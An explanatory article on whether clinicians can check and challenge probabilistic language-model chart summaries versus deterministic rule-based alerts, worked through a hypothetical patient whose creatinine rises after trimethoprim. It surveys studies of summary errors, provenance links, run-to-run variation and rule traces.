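# Probabilistic and deterministic outputs in clinical AI, and whether clinicians can challenge them

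## What separates a probabilistic clinical output from a deterministic one?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. For decades it consisted mostly of written rules that raise an alert when a recorded value crosses a threshold. Large language models, programs that generate text by choosing likely words, now appear alongside these rules on the same screen. One of their uses is to save time by condensing the patient's chart (notes, results, medications, orders and letters) into a paragraph or two. *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Scott, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians can spend up to a third of an encounter with a new patient reading and piecing together the record, and that generated summaries cut this time by around 20%.

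Both kinds of software produce findings, which are statements about one patient for a clinician to act on or dismiss. Text from a language model is probabilistic because its wording and content can differ between runs, while a written rule is deterministic because it gives the same result for the same inputs. Many developers conclude from this difference that rules are safer, because a clinician can see a rule's logic and challenge its finding, but nobody can read the logic behind a generated sentence.

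### One patient, two findings

In a hypothetical case, a hospital patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, rises from 0.9 mg/dL at the first blood test to 1.3 mg/dL 36 hours later. A doctor started the antibiotic trimethoprim the day before the second test. The ward's software displays two findings about the patient's kidneys.

| Generated summary (its sentence on the kidneys) | Rule-based finding |
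|---|---|
| "Renal function broadly stable." | "Acute kidney injury: criteria met. Creatinine rose 0.4 mg/dL in 36 hours." |

Creatinine that rises 44% in a day and a half is not stable, and a clinician who saw only the generated sentence would have no reason to look further. The rule's finding may still be wrong about the patient. Trimethoprim reduces the kidney's secretion of creatinine into the urine, so the blood level can rise while the kidneys filter as well as before. Less often, the drug damages the kidneys. If the harmless explanation is correct, the rule's numbers are right but its diagnosis is wrong, and the generated sentence is accurate about the kidneys only by luck. Someone has to find out which explanation is correct, and the two outputs give that person very different information to start from.

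### How a chart becomes a sentence

A language model has no stored information about the patient. For each run, other software assembles a context, the text the model receives, from instructions and pieces of the record. Charts are long, so a retrieval step often selects the pieces, such as recent notes and any results that match a search for "kidney". If retrieval picks up the 0.9 and a ward note describing the bloods as fine but misses the 1.3, the context doesn't show a rise and the model can hardly report one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, lists retrieval and context assembly as a separate source of variation. If the context has changed, the second run is not a repeat of the first, whatever the model's settings.

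The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the context it computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that developers choose. A low temperature piles probability onto the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal work an example with four tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their tokens are customer-service commands. Put kidney words in their place, let the text so far read "Renal function broadly", and the arithmetic comes out like this:

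| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stable" | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| "normal" | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| "worse" | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| "absent" | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A component called the decoder then picks a token. In sampling, it draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose share of that interval contains the number. At temperature 1.0, "stable" covers 0 to 0.637, "normal" covers 0.637 to 0.839 and "worse" covers 0.839 to 0.981. A draw of 0.50 therefore yields "stable", while a draw of 0.90 yields "worse" from the same chart, model and settings. With these scores, "worse" is chosen in roughly one run in seven. The chosen token is added to the context and the computation repeats for the next one, so any text after "broadly stable" is generated from a context that already describes the kidneys as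 stable.

The 0.637 is the probability of a word given a text, not the probability that the patient's kidneys are stable. The clinician normally doesn't see this number or the less likely words. The scores in the example are artificial, but real models' answers do vary. Researchers put four inpatient dilemmas to six models, five times each, and the same model often gave different recommendations for the same dilemma, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

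### How recorded values become a finding

The rule for the invented patient comes from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes, an international guideline body known as KDIGO. KDIGO (2012) defines acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, by any one of three conditions:

- serum creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours;
- serum creatinine rises to at least 1.5 times baseline, and the clinician knows or presumes that this happened within the past 7 days;
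- urine volume stays below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour for 6 hours.

A computer can check the two creatinine conditions with simple arithmetic. The rise from 0.9 to 1.3 is 0.4, which exceeds 0.3, and the samples were taken 36 hours apart, within the 48-hour window, so the first condition is met. The second is not, because 1.3 divided by 0.9 is 1.44, which is less than 1.5. The alert fires because only one condition has to be met. The same two values will produce the same alert every time, on any machine that runs the same rule, and a clinician can repeat the calculation by hand.

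Turning a guideline into software still requires decisions. *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs* describes a hospital alert system that used the patient's lowest creatinine from the preceding seven days in hospital as the baseline. KDIGO's text leaves room for a clinician to presume a baseline. The system also applied only the creatinine criteria and left out urine volume. Two hospitals could therefore both run deterministic versions of "the KDIGO rule" and get different results for the same patient.

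KDIGO is revising the definition itself. Its *acute kidney injury* page describes the 2026 draft as the first major update since 2012, and the draft adds structural biomarkers to the functional criteria. The draft put out for comment (KDIGO, 2026) defines the condition by abnormalities of kidney function or structure that arise within up to 7 days, "in the appropriate clinical context". Subtracting one creatinine value from another cannot establish whether the context is appropriate, so a creatinine rise the day after someone starts trimethoprim would be a matter for judgement, even though the arithmetic has not changed.

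### Repeatable does not mean inspectable

Writing about clinical AI often treats repeatability and inspectability as the same property. A system is repeatable if the same inputs give the same result, and inspectable if its user can read the inputs and follow the steps to the result. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), a preprint about safety documentation in the British health service, is a typical example. It includes a table contrasting deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input and is "transparent by design", with AI systems, which are variable and often opaque.

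This is a fair sketch of how a hospital's older rules compare with its newer models, but it doesn't work as a general account because each property occurs without the other. The table's use of "transparent" is also wrong, because it rests on developers having fully specified the logic. That makes the logic visible to developers, but how much a clinician on the ward can see depends on what the screen shows.

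A trained neural network can be deterministic and opaque and still output probabilities. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, point out that once developers lock a diagnostic network so that it stops learning, the same input always produces the same output. One could write out a complete account of how the network reached that output, neuron by neuron, but except in very simple cases the account would help nobody, because many of the weights correspond to nothing a human could interpret. In their example, the output is a 77% chance that the patient has condition X, a 10% chance of condition Y and a 13% chance of something the network cannot classify.

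A fixed risk score also reports a probability, and anyone can check it. Age and a few test results each add points, and a printed table converts the total into a percentage. The procedure isn't random, so the same values always produce the same percentage. The uncertainty is about the patient. The word "probabilistic" is therefore easy to misread in this field, because it can describe either how software produces an output or what the output is about.

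Even a language model's sampling is repeatable if an engineer fixes the starting point of the pseudo-random numbers and every computing condition. At temperature zero, the least random setting, most software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token at each step, which engineers call greedy decoding. In the kidney example, that would give "stable" on every run. People would naturally call such a product deterministic.

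Even without random sampling, a language model's output can vary. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the shape of the batch affects the order of addition. The token scores behind one patient's summary may therefore shift in their last digits depending on how many other requests arrived at the same time. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the shift can change which one the model picks.

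Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's top token. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, through 32,640 next-token decisions, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 decisions (0.19%), always where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. Nothing changed when they ran the texts alone a second time, so batching caused the changes. In a separate comparison of number formats, they counted 320 changes in the least precise format, 45 in the middle one and none in the most precise, which needs roughly twice the memory and computation.

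A summary takes hundreds of decisions. If each independently carried a 0.19% risk of changing, a 300-token summary would have about a 43% chance of at least one change. It is unclear how far this figure applies to a clinical product, because the model is tiny by current standards, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty warn that a flip rate is meaningless without its text length and batch size. For one model, they found no disturbance with texts of 512 tokens, but a disturbance in about half of all decisions with texts of 384 tokens in smaller batches. A vendor who tested only the longer texts would have missed the problem.

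The effect also occurs in larger models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a trial of one fixed prompt on Qwen3-8B, a model sixteen times the size. In a batch of eight, the output diverged at token 58 from the output of running the prompt alone, while the outputs from three other batches matched it. A trial of one prompt shows that batching can change the output, but not how often it does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies hardware as another cause. Greedy decoding did not guarantee the same output across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size.

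Many such changes will be harmless, such as "stable" becoming "unchanged", but some will not. Repeatability is of limited help, because a model that produced "renal function broadly stable" on every run would be just as wrong about the creatinine and no easier to follow.

### What a challenge takes

Challenging a finding means testing it against its inputs, its logic and the patient, and rejecting or correcting it if it fails. The idea comes partly from law: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) asked what that right would require in medicine. They argue that a right to disagree is useless without the information needed to contest a diagnosis effectively. They list thirteen items under four headings: the system's use of the patient's data, its potential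 biases, its performance, and the division of labour between the system and health professionals. The items that bear most directly on a single finding are the key inputs behind it, the alternatives to it, and the conditions that would lead to its reconsideration.

Ploug and Holm wrote for patients, but part of their argument also matters for clinicians and weakens the developers' case for rules. Other writers had wanted AI decisions to be simulatable, meaning that a person could work through every calculation from the inputs in reasonable time. The creatinine rule is easily simulatable, unlike a deep neural network. Ploug and Holm argue that a patient can contest a diagnosis by knowing the key indicators and how the system was built and tested, so even an opaque system can be contestable. If they are right, visible logic makes a challenge easier but isn't required for one.

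To challenge an output at the bedside, a clinician sees the claim, finds its inputs, follows its logic, tests it against the patient, and then changes the result.

A clinician has to see a claim to challenge it. Both findings about the invented patient are on the screen, but if the summary had left out the kidneys, there would be no sentence to dispute. The same is true of any omission, meaning a relevant fact in the chart that the summary leaves out.

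The rule uses exactly 0.9, 1.3 and the times of the two samples, so its designers can display these inputs. To find the inputs behind "broadly stable", the clinician has to search the chart, unless the software supplies a provenance link from the generated statement to the passage it is based on.

A clinician can follow the rule's logic with one subtraction and one comparison. The generated sentence comes only from a series of scores over tokens, and asking the model to reconsider is a poor substitute for reasons. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites an evaluation of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?", without adding clinical information, lowered diagnostic accuracy because the models abandoned more right answers than wrong ones. The paper recommends that clinicians verify the output without relying on the system's fluency,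 by checking the inputs and source evidence, looking for omissions, and comparing the output with the history and examination.

That comparison is the test against the patient, and rule-based outputs need it as much as generated text does. *Incidence and Predictors of Acute Kidney Injury Following Advanced Ovarian Cancer Cytoreduction* describes a British hospital where laboratory software flagged patients by KDIGO's criteria and clinical teams then ran a set of checks to confirm or refute the diagnosis. The checks were needed because patients on long-term dialysis set off the alert, and because creatinine can rise acceptably in patients who have just started certain heart failure drugs. For the invented patient, the test would mean reading the drug chart, asking about urine output and perhaps repeating the blood test after stopping the trimethoprim.

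The clinician also has to be able to change the result. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a clinician's presence alone is not oversight, and that clinicians need the power to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of an AI-mediated decision. Software does not always allow this, even when the rule is simple. In the alert system described in *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs*, a clinician could agree or disagree that the patient had acute kidney injury. Either answer silenced the alert for that clinician for 48 hours, but colleagues who opened the same chart still received it, even if the first clinician had correctly attributed the alert to trimethoprim rather than kidney injury.

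A clinician can have all five steps available and never take them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it, or to miss what the system does not flag. Ploug and Holm describe it as over-reliance on the performance of decision support and mention it together with deskilling. A tired doctor who reads "broadly stable" and moves on has accepted the output without checking. The doctor could also miss something the system does not flag. Suppose the second creatinine had been 1.1 mg/dL. A rise of 0.2 satisfies neither creatinine condition, so no alert appears, and the doctor takes the absence of an alert as a sign that the kidneys need no attention. The definition covers rules too, and a reputation for transparency might even make clinicians less inclined to check them. The claim to be tested is that deterministic components make challenge possible.

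## How can a clinician check a generated chart summary?

A clinician can check a generated summary by reading the chart it came from, but that takes the time the summary was meant to save. Realistically, clinicians check a few sentences and trust the rest. Whether that is enough depends on the error, because some errors can be found in seconds and others only by reading the full record.

### What each kind of error costs to catch

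In the earlier hypothetical case, a patient's creatinine rose from 0.9 to 1.3 mg/dL after a doctor started trimethoprim. A summary could mislead a reader about this patient's kidneys in several ways.

| Error | What the summary might contain | What a clinician must read to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Nephrology follow-up arranged", when nobody arranged it | The one passage the software gives as its source, or else the orders and letters |
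| Wrong date or attribution | "Creatinine 0.9 today", when 0.9 is the earlier result | The result and its timestamp |
| Misplaced emphasis | Four sentences on a resolved cough, then a clause on the kidneys | The whole summary, with some idea of what matters for this patient |
| Overstated diagnosis | "Possible drug-induced kidney injury", when the note mentions it only to dismiss it | The original passage and its context |
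| Omission | Nothing about the 1.3 | The results, which the summary gives no reason to open |

Invented details are the best known of these errors and often the easiest to catch. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), reviewers compared GPT-written summaries with the original notes and found 11 cases of invented follow-up, including rheumatology and neurology appointments. If the software shows the passage given as the source for a sentence, the mismatch is obvious. Otherwise, the clinician has to confirm that no such appointment exists, though they at least know what to search for.

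Errors of date and attribution are harder to catch because the words are in the chart. The same reviewers found an interim plan from a shift handover presented as the final plan, and a dose of paracetamol that a doctor had ordered but the patient never received. A clinician who searched for "paracetamol" would find the order and might well stop there. Models also get reasons wrong. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), which used simulated primary care records, one generated summary attributed a dose increase for a diabetes drug to worsening diabetes control. A reviewer who read the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the lower one, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test.

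Sometimes the reader can't tell how old the information is. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) asked hospital cancer staff to compare summaries by Claude Sonnet 3.7 with patient data from their company's app. The staff gave some of their lowest ratings for outdated information, and the company traced the problem to summaries that didn't clearly show what period they covered.

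A summary can mislead through its emphasis even if every sentence is true. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025), the research behind Penn LDI's summary, includes a dilemma about whether to transfuse a man with heart failure whose haemoglobin had fallen to 6.9 g/dL. Models that recommended a transfusion emphasised the usual threshold of 7, while models that recommended waiting emphasised the risk of overloading him with fluid. Both considerations are legitimate, so checking either answer fact by fact might find no errors. These models were giving advice, but a summary that emphasises one consideration could tilt a decision in the same way.

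A generated summary can overstate a diagnosis when the model misinterprets why a clinician wrote a phrase. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) give the example of a clinician who writes that a cancer's recurrence is "unlikely" only because the patient keeps asking about it. A model may take this to mean that the team is actively considering recurrence, an error they call diagnostic overcall. The passage is easy to find, but a reader needs some knowledge of how clinicians write to recognise the error.

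Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because nothing on the screen prompts a check. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of newborn intensive care, used a language model to look for omissions by comparing each summary with the full record. Clinicians only helped to design and validate the scoring.

"Renal function broadly stable" is a false statement about the creatinine, but an omission may have produced it, so it doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool at a Dutch academic hospital in which laboratory results reached the model only if somebody had written them in a note. Suppose the invented patient's ward note describes the bloods as fine and doesn't give the 1.3. The generated sentence then agrees with everything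 the model received, and a clinician who checks it against the note will confirm it. Opening the laboratory results would reveal the error within a minute, but only a clinician who already doubts the sentence will do that.

### How often summaries are wrong

Published error rates differ so widely that the method behind each one matters more than the number. Mehri and colleagues report some of the more reassuring results. They used GPT-4o, inside a tool from the records vendor Epic, to generate a counterpart to each of 292 discharge summaries that physicians had written during one week in April 2025. Eight clinicians rated the summaries, two to each pair, without knowing which version a physician had written. They found no significant difference in correctness and reported no invented information.

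The generated summaries were less complete, with a median score of 4.5 out of 5 against 5.0 for the physicians' versions. Twenty of them (6.8%) scored 2 or less. Ten of those lacked important parts of the clinical course, and nine lacked parts of the management plan. The generated summaries were shorter, averaging 124 words against 204. Both raters trusted 85.3% of the generated summaries for routine use, compared with 95.5% of the physicians' versions.

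The raters did not have the patients' full records. They could notice a gap if the physician's version filled it or if the text was visibly thin, but they could not find a fact that both versions left out. They also could not have told a plausible invention from a real fact. The 6.8% therefore reflects only noticeable gaps, and the true rate of omission is probably higher.

*Confidence Is Not Probability* (2026), a preprint, reports far less reassuring results. Its researchers used four open models to generate 2,000 summaries of American hospital records, and two board-certified physicians reviewed 200 of them. The physicians labelled 59.5% of those as problematic, and each found only one of the 200 fully trustworthy. The models were small by commercial standards, which may explain part of the gap with the Dutch results. The wording of the question must also explain some of it, because about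 40% of the summaries were not problematic but almost none were fully trustworthy. A stricter or looser threshold would therefore greatly change the reported rate of problems.

The preprint also casts doubt on studies that use a language model as the judge. One model flagged 93.4% of summaries as problematic, and another flagged 10.5%. Pairwise agreement among the two models and the physicians ranged from 0.009 to 0.151 on the kappa statistic, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A rate from an automated judge means little until physicians have checked a sample of its ratings, including the rate in the newborn study above.

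Physicians also make mistakes in summaries. In the comparison of simulated primary care records, raters identified 11 inaccuracies in the generated summaries and 12 in the clinicians' own. Hospital drafts may have a different mix of faults. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared generated accounts of hospital stays with physicians' versions. The generated ones needed less editing to approach a quality standard and were at least as complete, but they contained more confabulations (invented content). A clinician who judged those drafts by how finished they looked would have been misled about their accuracy.

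### Generating the summary again

A clinician who distrusts a summary could ask for another and compare the two. Landon and colleagues similarly suggest re-prompting a model or consulting more than one when seeking advice. Their experiment in March and April 2025 also shows that such a comparison can establish little. In 12 of the 24 pairings of model and dilemma, all five runs produced the same recommendation. The runs disagreed in the other 12, and in six of those they split three to two, including on whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleed.

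In one dilemma, a man with chronic kidney disease had a creatinine that rose overnight from 1.6 to 1.85 mg/dL. The rise of 0.25 is less than the 0.3 that KDIGO requires for acute kidney injury, and the ratio of 1.16 is well below the required 1.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently misapplied this definition and recommended against discharge all five times. Keeping the man in hospital was defensible, and GPT-o1 also recommended it, but Gemini's consistency was not a sign of sound reasoning. Newer models have replaced all the general-purpose ones in this experiment, so its rates may no longer hold.

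Other repeated-run studies also concern judgements about cases. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, three runs agreed completely in 61 of 90 combinations of case and guideline. Agreement was much higher in *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, at 95.1% to 96.6% between pairs of runs over 408 classifications. According to that paper, similar average performance across runs does not establish that the individual answers were the same. A vendor could therefore truthfully report a stable accuracy score for a product whose statements about a patient change from one run to the next.

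In the previous section's worked example, each run of the summary had a 0.142 chance of producing "worse", so five independent runs would produce the word at least once with probability $1 - 0.858^5$, or about 53%. The clinician would then have one "worse" among several reassuring sentences and would still have to open the results. If retrieval missed the 1.3 on every run, all five summaries would be missing the same information.

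Displaying the model's own token probabilities wouldn't help much either. *Confidence Is Not Probability* tested how well they separate sound summaries from problematic ones, and they scored an AUROC of 0.583, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A system that combined 26 checks, including consistency between runs, reached 0.695 when physicians supplied the labels.

### How a provenance link works

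Since the clinician has to return to the chart anyway, developers have tried to shorten the trip with provenance links, which lead into the patient's own record and not to the medical literature. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe one way to build such links:

1. The software keeps track of which note each summary sentence came from.
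2. It splits that note into sentences.
3. A separate model converts the summary sentence and every sentence in the note into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
4. The software scores the similarity of each pair and selects the highest-scoring sentence in the note.
5. It classes the summary sentence as verified if the score is at least 0.70, and as unverified otherwise.
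6. When the clinician clicks the summary sentence, the note opens beside it, scrolls to the selected sentence and highlights it.

The score in step 4 is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The similarity score reaches 1 when the two sentences' lists of numbers point in the same direction. A high score means that the sentences are close in meaning, but not that one supports the other. "Creatinine stable" and "creatinine no longer stable" share a subject and nearly all their words, so they could plausibly score high. The developers chose the 0.70 threshold through internal clinical review and acknowledge that they did not formally validate it. Calling a sentence "verified" because it passes this test overstates what the test shows.

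The design also displays only one source sentence for each claim. That works for "allergic to penicillin", but "renal function broadly stable" is a claim about change, which nobody can confirm from a single measurement. For the invented patient, the best match would probably be the ward note's remark that the bloods were fine.

Parambath and colleagues tested the interface with 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians between November 2023 and January 2024. In video sessions of about half an hour, participants read summaries of two synthetic charts, clicked any sentences they chose and described their thinking aloud. They gave the interface a mean score of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and one said it "saves a lot of time".

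The study did not measure how long checking took, how accurate it was, or whether anyone noticed an unsupported statement. It shows that clinicians like having links, which matters because they are unlikely to use a checking tool that irritates them, but it offers no evidence that links help them catch more errors. All three researchers hold equity in the company that developed the interface.

An earlier experiment with lay readers provides better evidence on error detection. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 summarise a medical note, divide the summary into small claims and link each claim to a passage in the note. Readers could point at a phrase in the summary to highlight its source. Twenty people, mostly members of a hospital's patient and family advisory council, answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors. They answered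 70% correctly with the links and 12.5% without, and took an average of 1.8 minutes with the links and 2.9 minutes without.

The links had a large effect. Without them, readers were wrong seven times out of eight, yet they felt about as sure of their answers as they did with links. When experts had already corrected the summaries, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (90% correct with links, 75% without).

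It is uncertain how far the result applies to clinicians. Physicians can read the note unaided, so they have less to gain. More importantly, the study's questions required participants to resolve a disagreement between summary and source. On a ward nobody asks such a question, and the clinician has to decide which of a dozen fluent sentences to check against the source.

The links can be wrong. Clinical informatics fellows reviewed 159 of them and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect, largely because the summary itself contained an error. A model created the links after writing the summary, so a link points to a passage that resembles the claim but may not be the one that led the model to write it.

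*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the model's own computation more directly. As a language model generates each token, it assigns attention weights to the tokens it has already received. The method averages these weights, finds the source sentence that received the most attention for each generated token, and cites the sentences that rank first for enough of the tokens. If attention is spread thinly over the source, the software can flag the generated sentence as poorly grounded. With a medically trained model, withholding the 20% of output scored as least grounded raised the share of faithful content from 61.7% to 72.6%, which left more than a quarter of the remaining text unfaithful. With a general-purpose model, the score detected invented content only slightly better than chance. The tests used radiology reports and conversations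 between doctors and patients, which are much shorter than a hospital chart.

### Why links do not reveal omissions

Each of these links starts from a sentence in the summary, so a fact the summary omits has no link. Every link can be correct and the clinician can still miss the 1.3. A clinician who checks several links and finds them all correct may even become more confident in a summary that lacks the most important fact.

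Traceable Text partly addressed the problem of omissions. Readers could hold down a key to highlight every source passage that had a counterpart in the summary, leaving the omitted material unhighlighted. Two participants noticed passages they wanted to understand that the summary didn't cover. Highlighting works for one short note. The source texts were typically about 300 words long, but the hospital records in Liu and colleagues' experiments ran to as many as 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. A good summary of such a record omits nearly all of it, so the clinician would have to read nearly the whole chart to check what was left out.

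The fellows who validated the Traceable Text summaries needed 10 to 25 minutes for a typical 150-word summary and its 300-word note. They checked every link and proposed corrections, which is more than a clinician would do, but their times give some idea of how long a thorough check takes.

### Whether checking leaves any time saved

Checking every draft thoroughly may take up the time saved in writing it. A small pilot by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, suggests this can happen. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports for patients with chronic conditions, which the open model Qwen3-8B had drafted from medication lists, device readings and conversations. Each section of text appeared beside a chart of the relevant data. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and raised one minor safety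 concern, which they corrected. They rated the effort saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant their usual practice of writing by hand, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers call this an accountability paradox because physicians remain responsible for the report and so verify all of it, however good the draft is. That explanation is reasonable, but the pilot can't confirm it and is weak evidence for a general claim about clinical AI. It relied on three people's impressions of an unfamiliar tool, and individual physicians' ratings ranged from 4.00 to 5.38. Nobody timed the reviews or recorded what the physicians read. The drafts were also messages for patients rather than chart summaries.

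A larger trial in routine care points mildly the other way. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week Stanford pilot in which 11 hospital physicians used summaries generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers found low potential for harm, less burnout and modest time savings. The two results are compatible if the Stanford physicians checked more selectively, or if hospital stays take longer to write up from scratch. Mehri and colleagues had also hoped to measure time, but the hospital's software could not yet supply the figures. A registered trial described in Veeva's *The accuracy and efficacy of large language model written hospital course summaries* is designed to measure both documentation time and the stability of the output.

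The amount of editing is a poor measure of safety in any of these studies, because a low figure can mean either that the draft was accurate or that reviewers missed its errors. For example, Small and colleagues' drafts needed less editing but contained more inventions.

### When a summary becomes part of the chart

Once a clinician files a summary, it joins the record that the next model reads. Liu and colleagues tested the effects of this using 300 hospital admissions recorded before language models existed, so that they controlled all the generated text. In one experiment, they inserted model-written summaries among the original notes and had other models write up the hospital stay. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of copied human text or boilerplate.

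When generated notes made up half the record, the main model's write-ups scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than those from records padded with copied snippets. The scores call for caution because a language model assigned them, but overlap with the physicians' own write-ups also fell for all seven models tested. The effect was modest, about half as large as the variation between repeated runs of the same summary. Copied notes reworded by a model did not cause comparable harm, so the harm came from the content of the generated notes, not their style.

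In the other experiment, the researchers planted a condition that was absent from the record. They had a model reword one passage of a note, and made a second version of that passage that also mentioned the condition as an open possibility. They compared the summaries that a model wrote from each version of the record. The main model included the planted condition in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the condition commonly accompanies the patient's main diagnosis, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The other models' rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The two models with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records included the planted condition most often, and the usual quality scores hardly changed.

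A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of these cases without knowing which summary came from the altered record. He judged only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses to be genuine overcalls and considered most of the others reasonable given the record. The automated rates therefore include some possibilities that a careful doctor might have raised anyway. Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls reached the summary, and he rated five of these as likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in management. The seven out of 14 can't be used to estimate how often genuine overcalls reach summaries, because the researchers deliberately chose half the sample from cases where the planted diagnosis had spread.

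The models almost always described the planted condition as possible, just as the altered note did. Their instructions were to preserve the notes' degree of certainty, so the summaries were faithful by that standard. A clinician who followed a provenance link from such a sentence would find a matching passage in the chart, and the summary would pass the check. To catch the error, the clinician would have to know that a model wrote the passage, then look for the examination or test result that should support it. In the kidney example, if a clinician files "renal function broadly stable", the next day's model will have two reassuring passages about the kidneys to work from, and the notes will still not contain the 1.3.

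## What does a rule-based finding show the clinician, and what does it hide?

Unlike the generated summary, the kidney alert for the invented patient can't omit the creatinine of 1.3, because without that result there would be no alert. The alert can also come with a rule trace, a record of which inputs the rule used, which conditions held and what followed.

### The trace for one patient

Suppose a nurse drew the first blood sample on Monday at 08:00 and the second on Tuesday at 20:00, and the patient took the first dose of trimethoprim on Monday afternoon. If the hospital's rule uses KDIGO's two creatinine conditions and leaves out urine volume, a full trace looks like this:

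| Step | Content of the trace |
|---|---|
| First value | Creatinine 0.9 mg/dL, Monday 08:00 |
| Second value | Creatinine 1.3 mg/dL, Tuesday 20:00 |
| Time between samples | 36 hours, within the 48-hour window |
| Condition 1: rise of at least 0.3 within 48 hours | 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4. Met |
| Baseline | Lowest creatinine of the past 7 days in hospital: 0.9 |
| Condition 2: at least 1.5 times baseline | 1.3 ÷ 0.9 = 1.44. Not met |
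| Condition 3: low urine volume for 6 hours | Not tested |
| Combination | One condition is enough |
| Conclusion | Acute kidney injury: criteria met |

A clinician can dispute any of these lines. If the nurse took Monday's sample from an arm with a drip running, the fluid may have diluted it and made the starting value too low. If the patient's creatinine is usually 1.2, 0.9 is a poor baseline. The clinician can also ask the nurses about the urine line.

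The most useful challenge here is that the rule took no account of trimethoprim, which the clinician can tell because no line in the table mentions medication. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the same point about American courts. Judges use COMPAS, a proprietary score, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The score does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. If the model were transparent, they could see the gap and allow for it. Like these judges, a clinician who reads "renal function broadly stable" cannot see what was left out, and so cannot tell whether trimethoprim affected that wording.

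Trimethoprim can raise creatinine without kidney dysfunction or damage, but it is unclear whether this effect explains the alert. Pharmacologists call such a rise "pseudo-AKI", and *Moving toward a contemporary classification of drug-induced kidney disease* lists trimethoprim among its causes. According to *The Metabolism of Creatinine and Its Usefulness to Evaluate Kidney Function*, ordinary doses raise creatinine by 15% to 30% while directly measured filtration stays the same. That would have raised this patient's creatinine from 0.9 to between 1.04 and 1.17, which is too small a rise to trigger the rule, but it actually rose by 44%.

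A simple calculation shows why the size matters. When creatinine is steady, the body clears as much as it makes. If secretion accounts for a fraction $s$ of clearance and a drug blocks all of it, the blood level rises until filtration alone can keep up:

$$\frac{\text{new creatinine}}{\text{old creatinine}} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

*Issues of Acute Kidney Injury Staging and Management in Sepsis* puts secretion at 10% to 20% of creatinine clearance, so blocking all of it would raise creatinine by 11% to 25%. The patient's 44% rise would require secretion to account for about 31% of clearance. That is possible in chronic kidney disease, where the fraction can reach 50% and creatinine may still be below 1 mg/dL. The same review says that such a rise usually doesn't exceed 0.4 to 0.5 mg/dL, and the patient's was 0.4. The drug is therefore enough to explain the rise in mg/dL, but not the percentage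 rise if secretion is in the 10% to 20% range.

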